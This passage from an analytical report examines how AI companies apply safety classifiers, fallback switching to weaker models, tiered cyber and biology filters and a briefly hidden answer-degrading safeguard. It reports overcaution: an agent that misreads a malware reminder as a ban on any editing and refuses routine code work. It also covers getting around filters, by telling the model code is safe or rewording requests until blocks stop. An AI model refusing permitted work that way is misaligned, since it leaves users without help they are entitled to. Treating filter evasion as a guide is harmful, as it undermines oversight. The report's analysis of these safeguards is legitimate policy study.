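| Opus 4.5 | 77.80% → 97.35% | 93.07% → 96.52% |
| Opus 4.1 | 48.16% → 84.29% | 94.43% → 98.52% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 63.06% → 95.10% | 96.56% → 98.20% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% → 96.73% | 84.92% → 86.07% |

The added text made every model refuse more malicious requests and complete more permitted ones, so shared safety instructions don't always make a weaker model less useful. The extra instructions may have made it clearer which security work was allowed. But Haiku 4.5 completed only about one percentage point more of the permitted requests and still failed to complete about one in seven.

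These tests couldn't rule out problems in ordinary programming, because the permitted requests were about sensitive tasks such as scanning a network or analysing the results of a penetration test. Users reported the problem in routine edits. In *Regression*, a Hacker News discussion, a user described generating code with Claude Managed Agents, an Anthropic service that runs agents for customers. The reminder appeared every time an agent read a file. The agent spent time and paid-for tokens checking for malware, concluded that the file was safe, and then refused to write any code because it took the reminder as a ban on editing.

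The wording makes this mistake easy to understand. Developers who intercepted the text found an instruction to alert the user if the file was malware, followed by the sentence "You MUST refuse to improve or augment the code." A model that connects the two sentences will refuse only if the code is malicious, but one that takes the second literally will refuse to edit any file. A model that follows instructions more literally could therefore be less useful here, even if it is better at recognising malware. Repeating the malware condition in the second sentence would probably fix the problem for both kinds of model.

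The user who complained didn't name the model, so the complaint doesn't show which models misread the reminder. The user said Anthropic had already dealt with the problem after an earlier Hacker News discussion, which suggests that the fix was incomplete. Another participant got around the problem by telling Claude that the code wasn't malware, after which it stopped checking those files. That works when someone is at the keyboard but is less practical for an agent that runs unattended.

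Anthropic seems to have stopped using the reminder on some models. When it released Opus 4.6, it said it would apply the reminder to that model. But in the later tests summarised in *Claude Code*, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview ran without it, and Sonnet 4.6 ran with it. Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of malicious requests without the reminder, compared with 80.94% for Sonnet 4.6 with it.

If the products used the same settings as these tests, Sonnet 4.6, the least capable of the three models, kept the extra warning. This isn't necessarily spillover, because Sonnet 4.6 was also the worst of the three at refusing malicious requests. A weaker model can do less damage with a harmful request, but it may need more explicit instructions to recognise one.

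## Switching a blocked request to another model

Fallback has a weaker model try to answer a blocked request, whereas filters and standing instructions restrict the model the user picked. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it called a fallback answer from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal". It also said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

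### In the Claude apps

Suppose the programmer from the earlier example picks Fable 5.2 this time and asks for code that proves her crash is exploitable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the steps that follow:

1. A classifier flags the request as offensive cybersecurity.
2. The app runs the same request again on Opus 4.8, in the same conversation. (A biology request would go to Opus 5.)
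3. The app shows her a notice of the switch.
4. The model picker stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation.

Because the picker stays on Opus, one flagged request can leave her without Fable's help on many harmless ones. If she next asks for a better variable name, Opus will answer that too unless she switches back to Fable by hand.

She can turn off automatic switching in the settings. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and she can either edit the request and try Fable again or send it to a weaker model herself. The setting doesn't change how strict the filter is.

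The app doesn't switch models after every block. If a user tries to make Fable reveal its hidden reasoning, the app just blocks the request. If Opus 4.8 also blocks the programmer's request, she has to edit her message and retry. Anthropic also suggests that people doing legitimate defensive work apply for verified access.

### Through the API

Developers who use the API get no fallback unless they ask for it. Without a fallback, a classifier's block is final, and software that checks only for error codes won't detect the block, as with Google Cloud's image filter.

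Anthropic offers three ways to add a fallback. Developers can let the API choose a model for each category of risk, choose up to three models themselves, or write their own retry code. Only a classifier's block triggers the automatic switch. If Fable itself declines a harmless request in an ordinary reply, the API treats the refusal as a finished answer and doesn't try another model.

When a developer names several models, the API tries them in order. If all of them decline, it returns the last one's refusal. It also returns a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or the developer has used up the allowance for it. A burst of false positives on the strong model can use up the weak model's capacity, after which the remaining requests fail.

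A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. If the developer is streaming the answer (receiving the text as the model writes it), the second model continues from where the first stopped. The second model gets the text written so far but not the first model's reasoning, so it may have to infer where the answer was going. Without streaming, the API discards the partial answer and the second model starts again.

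An agent often hands parts of a job to other agents, and the fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made inside a tool. If a developer sets it only at the top level, the main agent could recover from blocks while the agents it delegates to don't.

The API has no automatic fallback for Haiku 5.5 or for batches, which process many requests together at a later time. Developers often use either one for bulk jobs, and those who haven't written a retry will be missing results for any blocked requests.

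### Who pays for a blocked request

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, depending on the timing and category of the block. If a cybersecurity classifier stops a request before the model writes anything, the request is free. Anthropic does charge for blocks this early in three other categories: biology, the development of competing AI models, and the extraction of hidden reasoning. The company says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose these categories because they had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

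A biologist who attaches a long paper may therefore pay for Fable's blocked attempt and then pay again for Opus to read the paper and answer. A low false positive rate might not reassure her much, because Anthropic deliberately blocks a large fraction of dual-use biology on Fable and may not count a block on legitimate dual-use research as an error.

If the block comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and for the text already written, whatever the category. It also charges for the second model's answer, at that model's price.

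Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes one refund, which covers the extra cost of reprocessing a conversation after a switch. In a long conversation, the API caches the processed text so that the model can reread it cheaply. Each model has its own cache, so the new model has to process the whole conversation again. The refund is automatic if the developer uses the built-in fallback. Developers who write their own retry have five minutes to claim it. A block on Haiku 5.5 does not qualify for the refund.

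### Why the second model needs its own safeguards

Requests sent to a fallback model are much more likely to be harmful than requests overall. In the earlier example of a million requests, only one in 50,000 was harmful, compared with about one in 190 of those that the filter would pass to a fallback model. A fallback model with no safeguards of its own would answer all the requests it received, including requests for ransomware, which can do damage even if the code is mediocre.

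The second model needs a looser filter that still stops the worst requests, because the same filter would block every request the first one sent it. This probably explains why cybersecurity requests blocked on Fable go to the older Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5, whose cyber classifier came from Fable 5. Cybersecurity requests blocked on Opus 5 also go to Opus 4.8. Biology requests blocked on Fable can go to Opus 5 because Opus 5's biology filter is narrower.

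Spillover would undermine this arrangement. If Anthropic put Fable's cybersecurity filter on every model it sells, switching models would only delay the refusal. A company that relies on fallback therefore has a practical reason to keep at least one weaker model less restricted, and possibly to keep an old model running for that purpose.

In Anthropic's offensive cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 made no progress when it was set to block requests instead of switching them to Opus 4.8. With switching on, it performed about as well as Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. An attacker could have got the same help by choosing Opus 4.8 in the first place. An attacker may gain more from switching in a long conversation, because Opus can build on anything useful that Fable wrote before the block.

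### How one passage can cause repeated blocks

The classifiers check everything the model reads, so a saved memory, a search result or an old file in the programmer's project folder can trigger a block, and she may not know which one did. The API returns a short explanation, but in Anthropic's example it is only that the request "could enable cyber harm".

The flagged passage usually stays in the conversation, so if she switches back to Fable and asks about something else, the classifiers scan the passage again and may block her again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message. It tells developers that they must remove or rephrase the part that caused the refusal, or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. A coding session can therefore stay blocked long after the developer has started a different task.

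Starting a new conversation removes the old messages, but it may not help if the passage that triggered the block is in a saved memory or a file that the new conversation also uses. Switching to a weaker model doesn't remove the passage either, and whether that model's classifiers block it depends on how strict they are.

For about an hour, the API sends later requests in the conversation straight to the weaker model. To do this, it uses a stored fingerprint of the conversation so far and the name of the model that answered, without reading the passage again. Anthropic doesn't store the messages themselves for this purpose. The routing spares the developer from paying for an attempt that would probably fail, but it also sends harmless follow-ups to the weaker model instead of Fable. Because the fingerprint depends on the text, editing the flagged message should also end the automatic routing.

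The software around a model can also affect how often the filters trigger. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis with two harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. On one benchmark, SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with a harness called Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. Opus 5, however, refused more often with Claude Code on the benchmarks unrelated to biosecurity. The model and tasks were the same in each comparison, so the difference must come from the harness, perhaps from its instructions or from how much data it gives the model at once. A user who gets blocked often might therefore be blocked less when using the same model in another product.

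### OpenAI's switches go both ways

OpenAI has also moved users between models, in two cases that differ in direction. In early 2026, when its systems flagged a request to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a cyber risk, it sent the request to an older model. As with Anthropic's fallback, a less capable model handled the request because the newer one was better at the work that worried the company.

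OpenAI had done the reverse in September 2025, when it began sending sensitive ChatGPT conversations from GPT-4o to stricter models. People who had chosen an older model found that a newer, more restricted one was answering them.

An older model is a sensible substitute when the danger is that the answer will be too useful to an attacker. In a sensitive personal conversation, the danger is instead that the model will respond badly to someone vulnerable, and a weaker model is no less likely to do that.

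OpenAI switched GPT-4o users because of the subject of their conversation, not the dangerous abilities of its newer models, so this isn't strictly spillover. The effect was similar, though, because users who had picked the older model got the newer one's restrictions. The harm from a mistaken switch also differs. A programmer whom OpenAI wrongly switches gets weaker code, while someone who likes the way GPT-4o talks loses the quality they chose it for, even if the replacement is better by every other measure.

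### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Users can object to a switch only if they know about it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards was designed to make the model's answers worse without notifying the user. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across many machines.

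Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card. The original passage, reproduced in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, listed three possible methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model reads.
- **Steering vectors** are numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behavior in some direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of the model's weights, or a few extra ones, while leaving the rest alone.

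Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's stated concern was that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic thought some developers would ignore the ban.

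Objections began within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several of them. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its top model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same research, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, worried about researchers whose work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease includes building AI.

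Critics objected both that Anthropic was restricting AI research at all and that it was doing so secretly. When the restrictions are secret, a researcher who tries an idea with Fable's help and fails can't tell whether the idea was bad or Fable's help was restricted. She also can't report a mistaken restriction that she doesn't know about, so some of Anthropic's errors would have gone uncorrected.

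Anthropic backed down the next day. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." From that week, Anthropic would visibly switch flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did with cybersecurity and biology requests, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. On 11 June the company rewrote the relevant parts of the system card.

Anthropic also told developers that it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust, and that takes time (quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison, 2026). Someone who sees a notice each time the filter triggers can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, the filter has to cover requests well beyond the ones that matter. Anthropic gives the same reason for its safety margin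 in cybersecurity. A hidden filter can be narrower because attackers can't see when it triggers. Anthropic therefore warned that users might see more false positives after the change.

This is a reasonable account of the trade-off, but the hidden version also had problems that a false positive rate doesn't measure. According to Anthropic's system card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, though the company had addressed the resulting apparent distress before release. Interfering inside a model can have side effects that switching to another model avoids.

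The visible fallback addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the one about access. Lambert's newsletter praised the quick change but said it didn't fully repair trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category, but the company has extended it to Opus 5.5, which has similar classifiers for the development of frontier models. Anthropic sends the requests they flag to Opus 5.

### What a benchmark measures after a switch

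Even a visible switch can confuse people who test models. A benchmark score normally describes one model, but a test of Fable 5 with fallback on may measure Fable on some questions and Opus 4.8 on others. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article about how independent testers dealt with this, reports that Claude Code recorded switches in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had produced each answer.

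Testers also had to decide how to score a blocked question. Fable 5 often refused questions from the testing company Vals AI, especially on biology and cybersecurity, and Vals AI let Opus 4.8 take over whenever it did. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a score of 93.18%, which *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* identifies as the result on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The article also reports that when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score dropped to 55.56% and Fable 5's rank on the test fell from second to 94th.

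GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the gap of 37.6 percentage points is about 75 questions that Opus 4.8 got right after Fable 5 had refused them. Both scores are correct, but they apply to different users. A scientist using the Claude app, where switching is on by default, would get results close to the higher score, while a developer who calls the API without setting up a fallback would get the lower one.

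The higher score is also a poor measure of Fable 5's own knowledge of science. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, scored 94.1% in Anthropic's test. The nearly equal score with fallback shows that Opus 4.8 was good enough to stand in on these questions, which are now fairly easy for the strongest models. On harder tasks, switching models can reduce performance more.

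Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has results for the later model on more difficult work, this time with both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 available as fallbacks:

| Model and benchmark | Fallback answers accepted | Fallback answers counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
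| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The score on the Vals Index, which combines several tests of economically useful work, hardly changed. An average can hide a large loss in the few fields that the filters cover.

On SRE Bench, a weaker model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The two percentages imply that Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), while 32 of the 195 tasks done with help passed (16%). The tasks that trigger a cybersecurity filter could also be the hardest, which may explain some of the difference. But a user who chose Fable 5.1 for this kind of work would have it working alone on only about a quarter of the tasks.

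The same caution applies to Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks meant to close the gap between benchmark success and real economic impact (Sun et al., 2026). According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the benchmark's evaluators found that Fable 5's pass rate was 22.8% on tasks it answered itself and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% when tested separately.

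The difference of 5.2 percentage points does not measure how much each switch lowered the chance of success. Fable 5 had often started a task before the switch, so some of the diverted results are partly its own work, and the two groups contained different tasks. A fair estimate would need Fable 5's results on the diverted tasks with the filters off, which the evaluators couldn't get because Mythos 5 wasn't public.

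The published figures are also not fully consistent. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and had a combined pass rate of 22.0%. If 35% of tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the rest had a pass rate of 22.8%, the combined rate would be about 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks were diverted. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently, but until that is clear, the pass rates are only a rough guide.

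Anthropic's own results show how switching models can narrow a strong model's lead. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding in a command-line environment, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of its attempts falling back to Opus 4.8. Its lead over Opus 4.8 was about 70% smaller than Mythos 5's. Each score comes from 445 attempts, and gaps this small could be partly chance. Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block the core task.

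A model's scores can also change when only its safeguards change. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a wider filter, Mercor tested it again on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. On tasks that involve building connections between systems, the score fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. On debugging from data that running software produces, it fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. This matches Anthropic's admission that the new classifier flagged more routine debugging. The model still ranked first overall, but a customer who had picked it for debugging based on the first result could not have predicted the second.

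Testers are starting to account for these switches. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, can retry a blocked request on other models and records which model produced each answer. Public leaderboards often show less. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* publishes the current leaderboard for that benchmark, which Opus 5.5 leads with a pass rate of 38.2%. The table lists each model's cost, running time and token use, but not how much of the work another model did.

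## What developers say they do for each model

A developer can give each model its own filters, instructions and fallback. Anthropic says it gives more capable models stronger safeguards. In practice, it sorts its models into a few broad groups, and a model's group often depends on which other model Anthropic compares it with.

### Safety levels in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic assigned each new model an AI Safety Level (ASL) under its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-3 added protections against model theft and catastrophic misuse, including classifiers meant to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need ASL-3, but the company prepared the standard because it expected that its next models might.

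Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard to Opus 4. In September 2025, it also applied the standard to Sonnet 4.5, a model from a cheaper tier. Anthropic explains in the system card that Sonnet 4.5 outperformed Opus 4.1, an ASL-3 model, on many tests. The company had not established that Sonnet 4.5 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, but it could not clearly rule this out, so it applied the standard as a "precautionary, provisional action".

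Haiku 4.5 came out a month later under the less strict ASL-2 standard. In Anthropic's tests to rule out the need for ASL-3, the model stayed well below the thresholds, with results similar to those of Sonnet 4, another ASL-2 model. Safety levels depended more on test results than on tier, so at the end of 2025 the newest Sonnet had the same level as Opus, while the previous Sonnet had the same level as Haiku.

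The difference affected ordinary work. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* lists harmless text that could trigger the weapons filters, including hexadecimal sequences and the hashes that identify versions of a program's code. Such strings can look like an attempt to disguise a request, so a programmer who pasted a version history into Sonnet 4.5 could trigger a bioweapons filter.

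Without the ASL-3 filters, Haiku 4.5's safety depended more on its own training. When Anthropic's testers asked it how to synthesise the smallpox virus, it gave warnings and then a high-level, theoretical outline. The older Haiku 3.5 refused. Anthropic judged the outline far too vague to be harmful but planned to correct the behaviour. However, Haiku 3.5 also refused 4.26% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as a question about the warning signs of radicalisation, compared with 0.02% for Haiku 4.5. A small model can therefore be too strict because of its own training, even when a stronger model's safeguards have no influence on it.

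In February 2026, Anthropic instead set Sonnet 4.6's level by comparing it with Opus 4.6, which already had ASL-3. Sonnet 4.6 scored at or below Opus 4.6 on the automated tests, so Anthropic released it under the same standard. This comparison is a good reason to think ASL-3 was strict enough for Sonnet 4.6, but it doesn't show that the model needed ASL-3. To show that, Anthropic would have had to compare it with models below the threshold, as it did with Haiku 4.5.

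ASL-3 probably suited Sonnet 4.6, because its predecessor already had it and Sonnet 4.6 was close to Opus 4.6 in capability. On a set of unusual biology questions, Sonnet 4.6 scored 59.3% and Opus 4.6 scored 60.3%. But the comparison with Opus 4.6 would also justify ASL-3 for a much weaker model, because any model that scores below Opus 4.6 is safe enough with Opus 4.6's safeguards.

### Sonnet 5's cybersecurity blocks

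Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026. In the model's system card, Anthropic states that its cybersecurity safeguards are "scaled to each model's capabilities" and to how much a model could help attackers beyond what other widely used models and tools offer. Although it describes Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 as more capable than Sonnet 5, it sets similar safeguards for all three, explaining that they are all far less capable than Mythos 5.

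The classifiers for Sonnet 5 cover three categories of request. By default, they block prohibited use and high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, but allow other dual-use work, such as detecting vulnerabilities.

According to *Section 3*, an independent summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic already used this scheme on that model, with probes monitoring three categories. Only vetted partners could use the model.

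Anthropic also measured what Sonnet 5 could do with all these safeguards off. ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and divides the work of exploiting each one into 16 measurable steps. In the Firefox test, the model starts with known crashes and has to turn one into an exploit that can copy a secret file. Each model gets 250 attempts. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model has to find and exploit a flaw in open-source software without hints about where it is.

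| Safeguards off | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 132 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ExploitBench: average steps completed, out of 16 | 10.80 | 5.56 | 4.18 | 3.07 |
| Firefox: attempts that gave a full exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least some success | 80.0% | 61.5% | 54.5% | 31.6% |

These results support part of Anthropic's reasoning. Mythos 5 is far better than the other models at writing complete exploits, and it would make little sense to give Sonnet 5 the same safeguards. The case for grouping Sonnet 5 with Opus 4.8 is weaker. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 made at least partial progress in 68.8% of attempts, compared with 13.2% for Sonnet 5. But the two were fairly close on OSS-Fuzz, and Sonnet 5's best results were better, since it reached the second-highest grade on two targets and Opus 4.8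 never reached that grade.

In a fourth test, CyberGym, the model must reproduce a known vulnerability from a description. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 78.1% of the 1,507 tasks. Sonnet 5 succeeded in 52.7%, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, the model it replaced.

With the default safeguards on, Sonnet 5 scored zero on CyberGym, OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test. The safeguards made little difference on the Firefox test, since the model couldn't write a full exploit without them either. On CyberGym, they prevented about 790 successes. Anthropic allows Sonnet 5 to detect vulnerabilities, so the zero suggests that its classifiers treat producing an input that triggers a flaw as exploit development. Detecting a flaw and triggering it are closely related for defenders, who usually confirm that a suspected flaw is real by triggering it.

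### Did Sonnet 4.6 have the same blocks?

Sonnet 4.6 almost certainly didn't have these blocks by default. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Sonnet 5*, says the new model launched "with cyber safeguards enabled by default" because it is stronger than its predecessor. That would be an odd reason if Sonnet 4.6 had the same safeguards.

Other documents point the same way. Four days before the launch, Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduced documentation from the coding tool Cursor that describes Anthropic's cyber safeguards as applying to the latest generations of Opus models and doesn't mention Sonnet. Anthropic later said that its verified access programme had covered Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.7, and Sonnet 5 before October 2026. The programme lifts blocks, so Sonnet 4.6 may be missing because it had none. Earlier in 2026, gentic.news' *Claude Code's New Cybersecurity Guardrails* advised security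 researchers to switch to Sonnet when Opus 4.6 blocked them. This is a weak source, but its advice would have been useless if Sonnet had blocked the same work.

Sonnet 5 therefore added restrictions to a tier that had few or none of this kind under Sonnet 4.6. The change affected many people because Sonnet 5 became the default model on the Free and Pro plans. Free users couldn't use verified access to have the blocks lifted.

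Anthropic's reason for the change is partly sound. Sonnet 5 was much better than Sonnet 4.6 on OSS-Fuzz, and finding new flaws without guidance is probably more useful to an attacker than reproducing known ones. But the announcement cites the Firefox test, where Sonnet 5 had 33 partial successes in 250 attempts and Sonnet 4.6 had 22, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

The uplift criterion is also hard to apply to Sonnet 5, because blocking a task on one model does little to stop an attacker who can easily do it with another. An attacker who wanted to reproduce known flaws could have done better with Sonnet 4.6 while Anthropic kept it available. Anthropic also reviewed the flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5 and confirmed that two other companies' models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same ones.

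Sonnet 5 is therefore close to a case of spillover through a copied setting. In the announcement, Anthropic says the model has the same safeguards as Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and there is only modest evidence that Sonnet 5's own abilities required them. It isn't a clear case because Anthropic did assess Sonnet 5 separately, judged its overall cybersecurity risk to be low, and gave that as the reason for not using Fable 5's stricter filter.

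Politics may also have influenced the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* reports that Anthropic discussed the release in its talks with the Trump administration, which had abruptly asked the company to take down its most powerful models over security concerns. A new model with no cyber blocks might have been harder to defend in those talks, but Axios doesn't report that they affected the safeguards.

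### The Opus 4.7 trial

In April 2026, Anthropic began testing cyber blocks on Opus 4.7 while still limiting Mythos Preview to vetted partners. According to Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.7 with Automated Real-Time Cybersecurity Safeguards*, the company planned to use data from the model's live deployment to decide how to release more capable models safely. *Claude Opus* adds that Anthropic had deliberately reduced Opus 4.7's offensive abilities compared with Mythos Preview, so the new blocks covered tasks at which the model had already been weakened.

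Such a trial is safer on a weaker model because an attacker gets less help if the filter misses a harmful request. The trial can also reveal false positives early, since real users send harmless requests that a company wouldn't think to test. And Anthropic could practise handling appeals and applications for verified access before mistakes had more serious consequences.

Anthropic could learn less about determined attackers from the trial. Someone with a new jailbreak has little reason to use it on Opus 4.7 if a stronger model will soon be available, especially since using it would give Anthropic a chance to fix the weakness. A filter that seems robust on a weaker model may therefore have faced only weaker attacks.

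Anthropic also widened the filter's safety margin before using it on the stronger model, Fable 5, which came out less than eight weeks after Opus 4.7. Data from Opus 4.7 could show how often the narrower filter blocked harmless work, but could give only a rough idea of how often the wider one would.

Anthropic kept its blocks on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 after launching Fable 5, and applied the same ones to Sonnet 5 three weeks after Fable 5 first appeared. By then, Anthropic could learn about filters on its strongest public model from that model's own users, at least while it was available, so the blocks on weaker models needed another justification. There is some justification for the blocks on Opus 4.8, which wrote full Firefox exploits in 8.8% of attempts, and less for those on Sonnet 5, which wrote none.

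Anthropic first let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities and later extended that rule to its strongest model, Fable 5.1. In July, thezvi reported in *Claude Opus 5* that, with Opus 5's looser filter, the share of tasks that triggered a classifier on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%, and asked why Anthropic couldn't apply the improvement to Fable as well. In September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code but kept Fable 5's other dual-use blocks.

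Opus 5 is allowed to scan source code, but its classifiers flag attempts to find flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software. thezvi points out that this favours companies that share only the compiled version. These companies can check their own source code with Opus 5, while customers and independent researchers who have only the compiled program may not get the same help.

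### Two levels of biology filter

Anthropic's biology safeguards vary more clearly with the model. The company now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic has two filters, one for each kind of concern. The narrower one screens for attempts to get help with known weapons. The broader one also restricts dual-use research in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. Fable 5 has the broader filter even though Anthropic concluded that its underlying model doesn't reach CB-2. Anthropic said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no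 safeguards.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic acknowledges that some users are worse off when Fable 5's biology filter diverts their requests to Opus 5, which has a narrower filter. The company accepts this because misuse of Fable in biology could be catastrophic.

Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the broader filter and Sonnet 5.5 the narrower one, though the two models have similar overall ability. On the company's capability index, which combines many tests, Opus 5.5 scored 169.12 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93. Their results were also similar on three tests related to known weapons. But Anthropic found that Sonnet 5.5 struggled with long, open-ended research, and estimated that it was well below Opus 5.5 at helping to develop new weapons.

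This is the opposite of spillover. Anthropic had a stricter, broader filter ready but chose not to use it on a cheaper model it was releasing in the same month. The decision depended on a test of the specific ability the filter is meant to control. The two models' general capability scores would have been a reason to treat them alike.

A small model's group can change quickly, as Haiku's did. In October 2025, Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 protections on Haiku 4.5. A year later it treated Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1, because it scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5 on four related tests. Haiku 5.5 also did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. Anthropic didn't treat that one high score as a reason to apply the broader filter.

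### Safeguards on each model in December 2026

The table combines Anthropic's descriptions of its current models and of Opus 5, which still answers some requests that stronger models block. An arrow shows where a blocked request can be sent. A dash means Anthropic's descriptions of that model's safeguards don't specify the setting.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier model development | Extraction of reasoning |
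|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | — | Narrower filter | — | — |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High-risk work blocked without verified access | Narrower filter | — | — |
| Opus 5 | Exploits, penetration testing and scans of compiled code → Opus 4.8 | Narrower filter | No filter | Blocked outright |
| Opus 5.5 | Same categories as Opus 5 → Opus 4.8 | Broader filter → Opus 5 | Small set of tasks → Opus 5 | Blocked outright |
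| Fable 5.2 | Offensive work → Opus 4.8 | Broader filter → Opus 5 | Small set of tasks filtered | Blocked outright |

It is unclear which cyber safeguards Haiku has. A July 2026 version of Anthropic's help article on real-time cyber safeguards included a note that it "applies only to Opus and Sonnet class models", which suggests that Haiku didn't have the same blocks. But the note also left out Fable, which had cyber blocks and its own help article, so a model missing from the note wasn't necessarily unrestricted. The current verified access programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not Haiku.

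The filters for frontier model development don't follow ability as closely as the biology filters do. Anthropic applies them to Opus 5.5, but not to Opus 5, for tasks such as writing kernels, the low-level code that runs calculations on AI chips. Yet Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists Opus 5 alongside Mythos 5 as its previous frontier in automated AI research, and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had the filter.

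There could be a good reason for this. The filter covers only a few tasks, and Fable 5 may have been much better than Opus 5 at those in particular. Anthropic also needs Opus 5 as the fallback for these requests on Opus 5.5. Still, a competitor who wanted help with these tasks could have used Opus 5.

A model's tier has also become a poor guide to its ability. In October, Anthropic called Opus 5.5 "our most capable cyber model yet", and it has also described the model as level with or ahead of Fable 5.1 on many tests. Yet Anthropic describes the same categories of cyber blocks for Opus 5.5 as for Opus 5, while Fable 5.1's safeguards were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. If the filters on the two Opus models had the same cut-offs, Anthropic was filtering Fable 5.1 more strictly than a model that was at least as capable, but the shared description doesn't prove that the cut-offs were the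 same.

Anthropic's documents can also be inconsistent. Its help article on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 says Opus 5.5 "isn't currently available" in the verified access programme, but its article on the programme lists it among the first models in the October version. The help article is probably out of date. A security professional who read only that article might wrongly conclude she had to use an older model.

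Anthropic's models vary much less in their own refusals than in the filters around them. Anthropic gave several models 61 harmful cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, ten times each, without the extra safeguards in its products. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of them, Sonnet 5.5 85.2%, Opus 5.5 81.0% and Mythos 5.1 88.5%. Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of the permitted security requests. Anthropic seems to train all its tiers to a similar refusal standard and to distinguish between them mostly with classifiers.

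This division makes practical sense because a developer can change a classifier's setting in a day, while changing a model's trained behavior takes longer and can affect unrelated answers. Harmful intent also looks much the same whichever model receives the request, so there is little reason to train a small model to help with ransomware just because the ransomware it writes would be less effective.

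### OpenAI and Google

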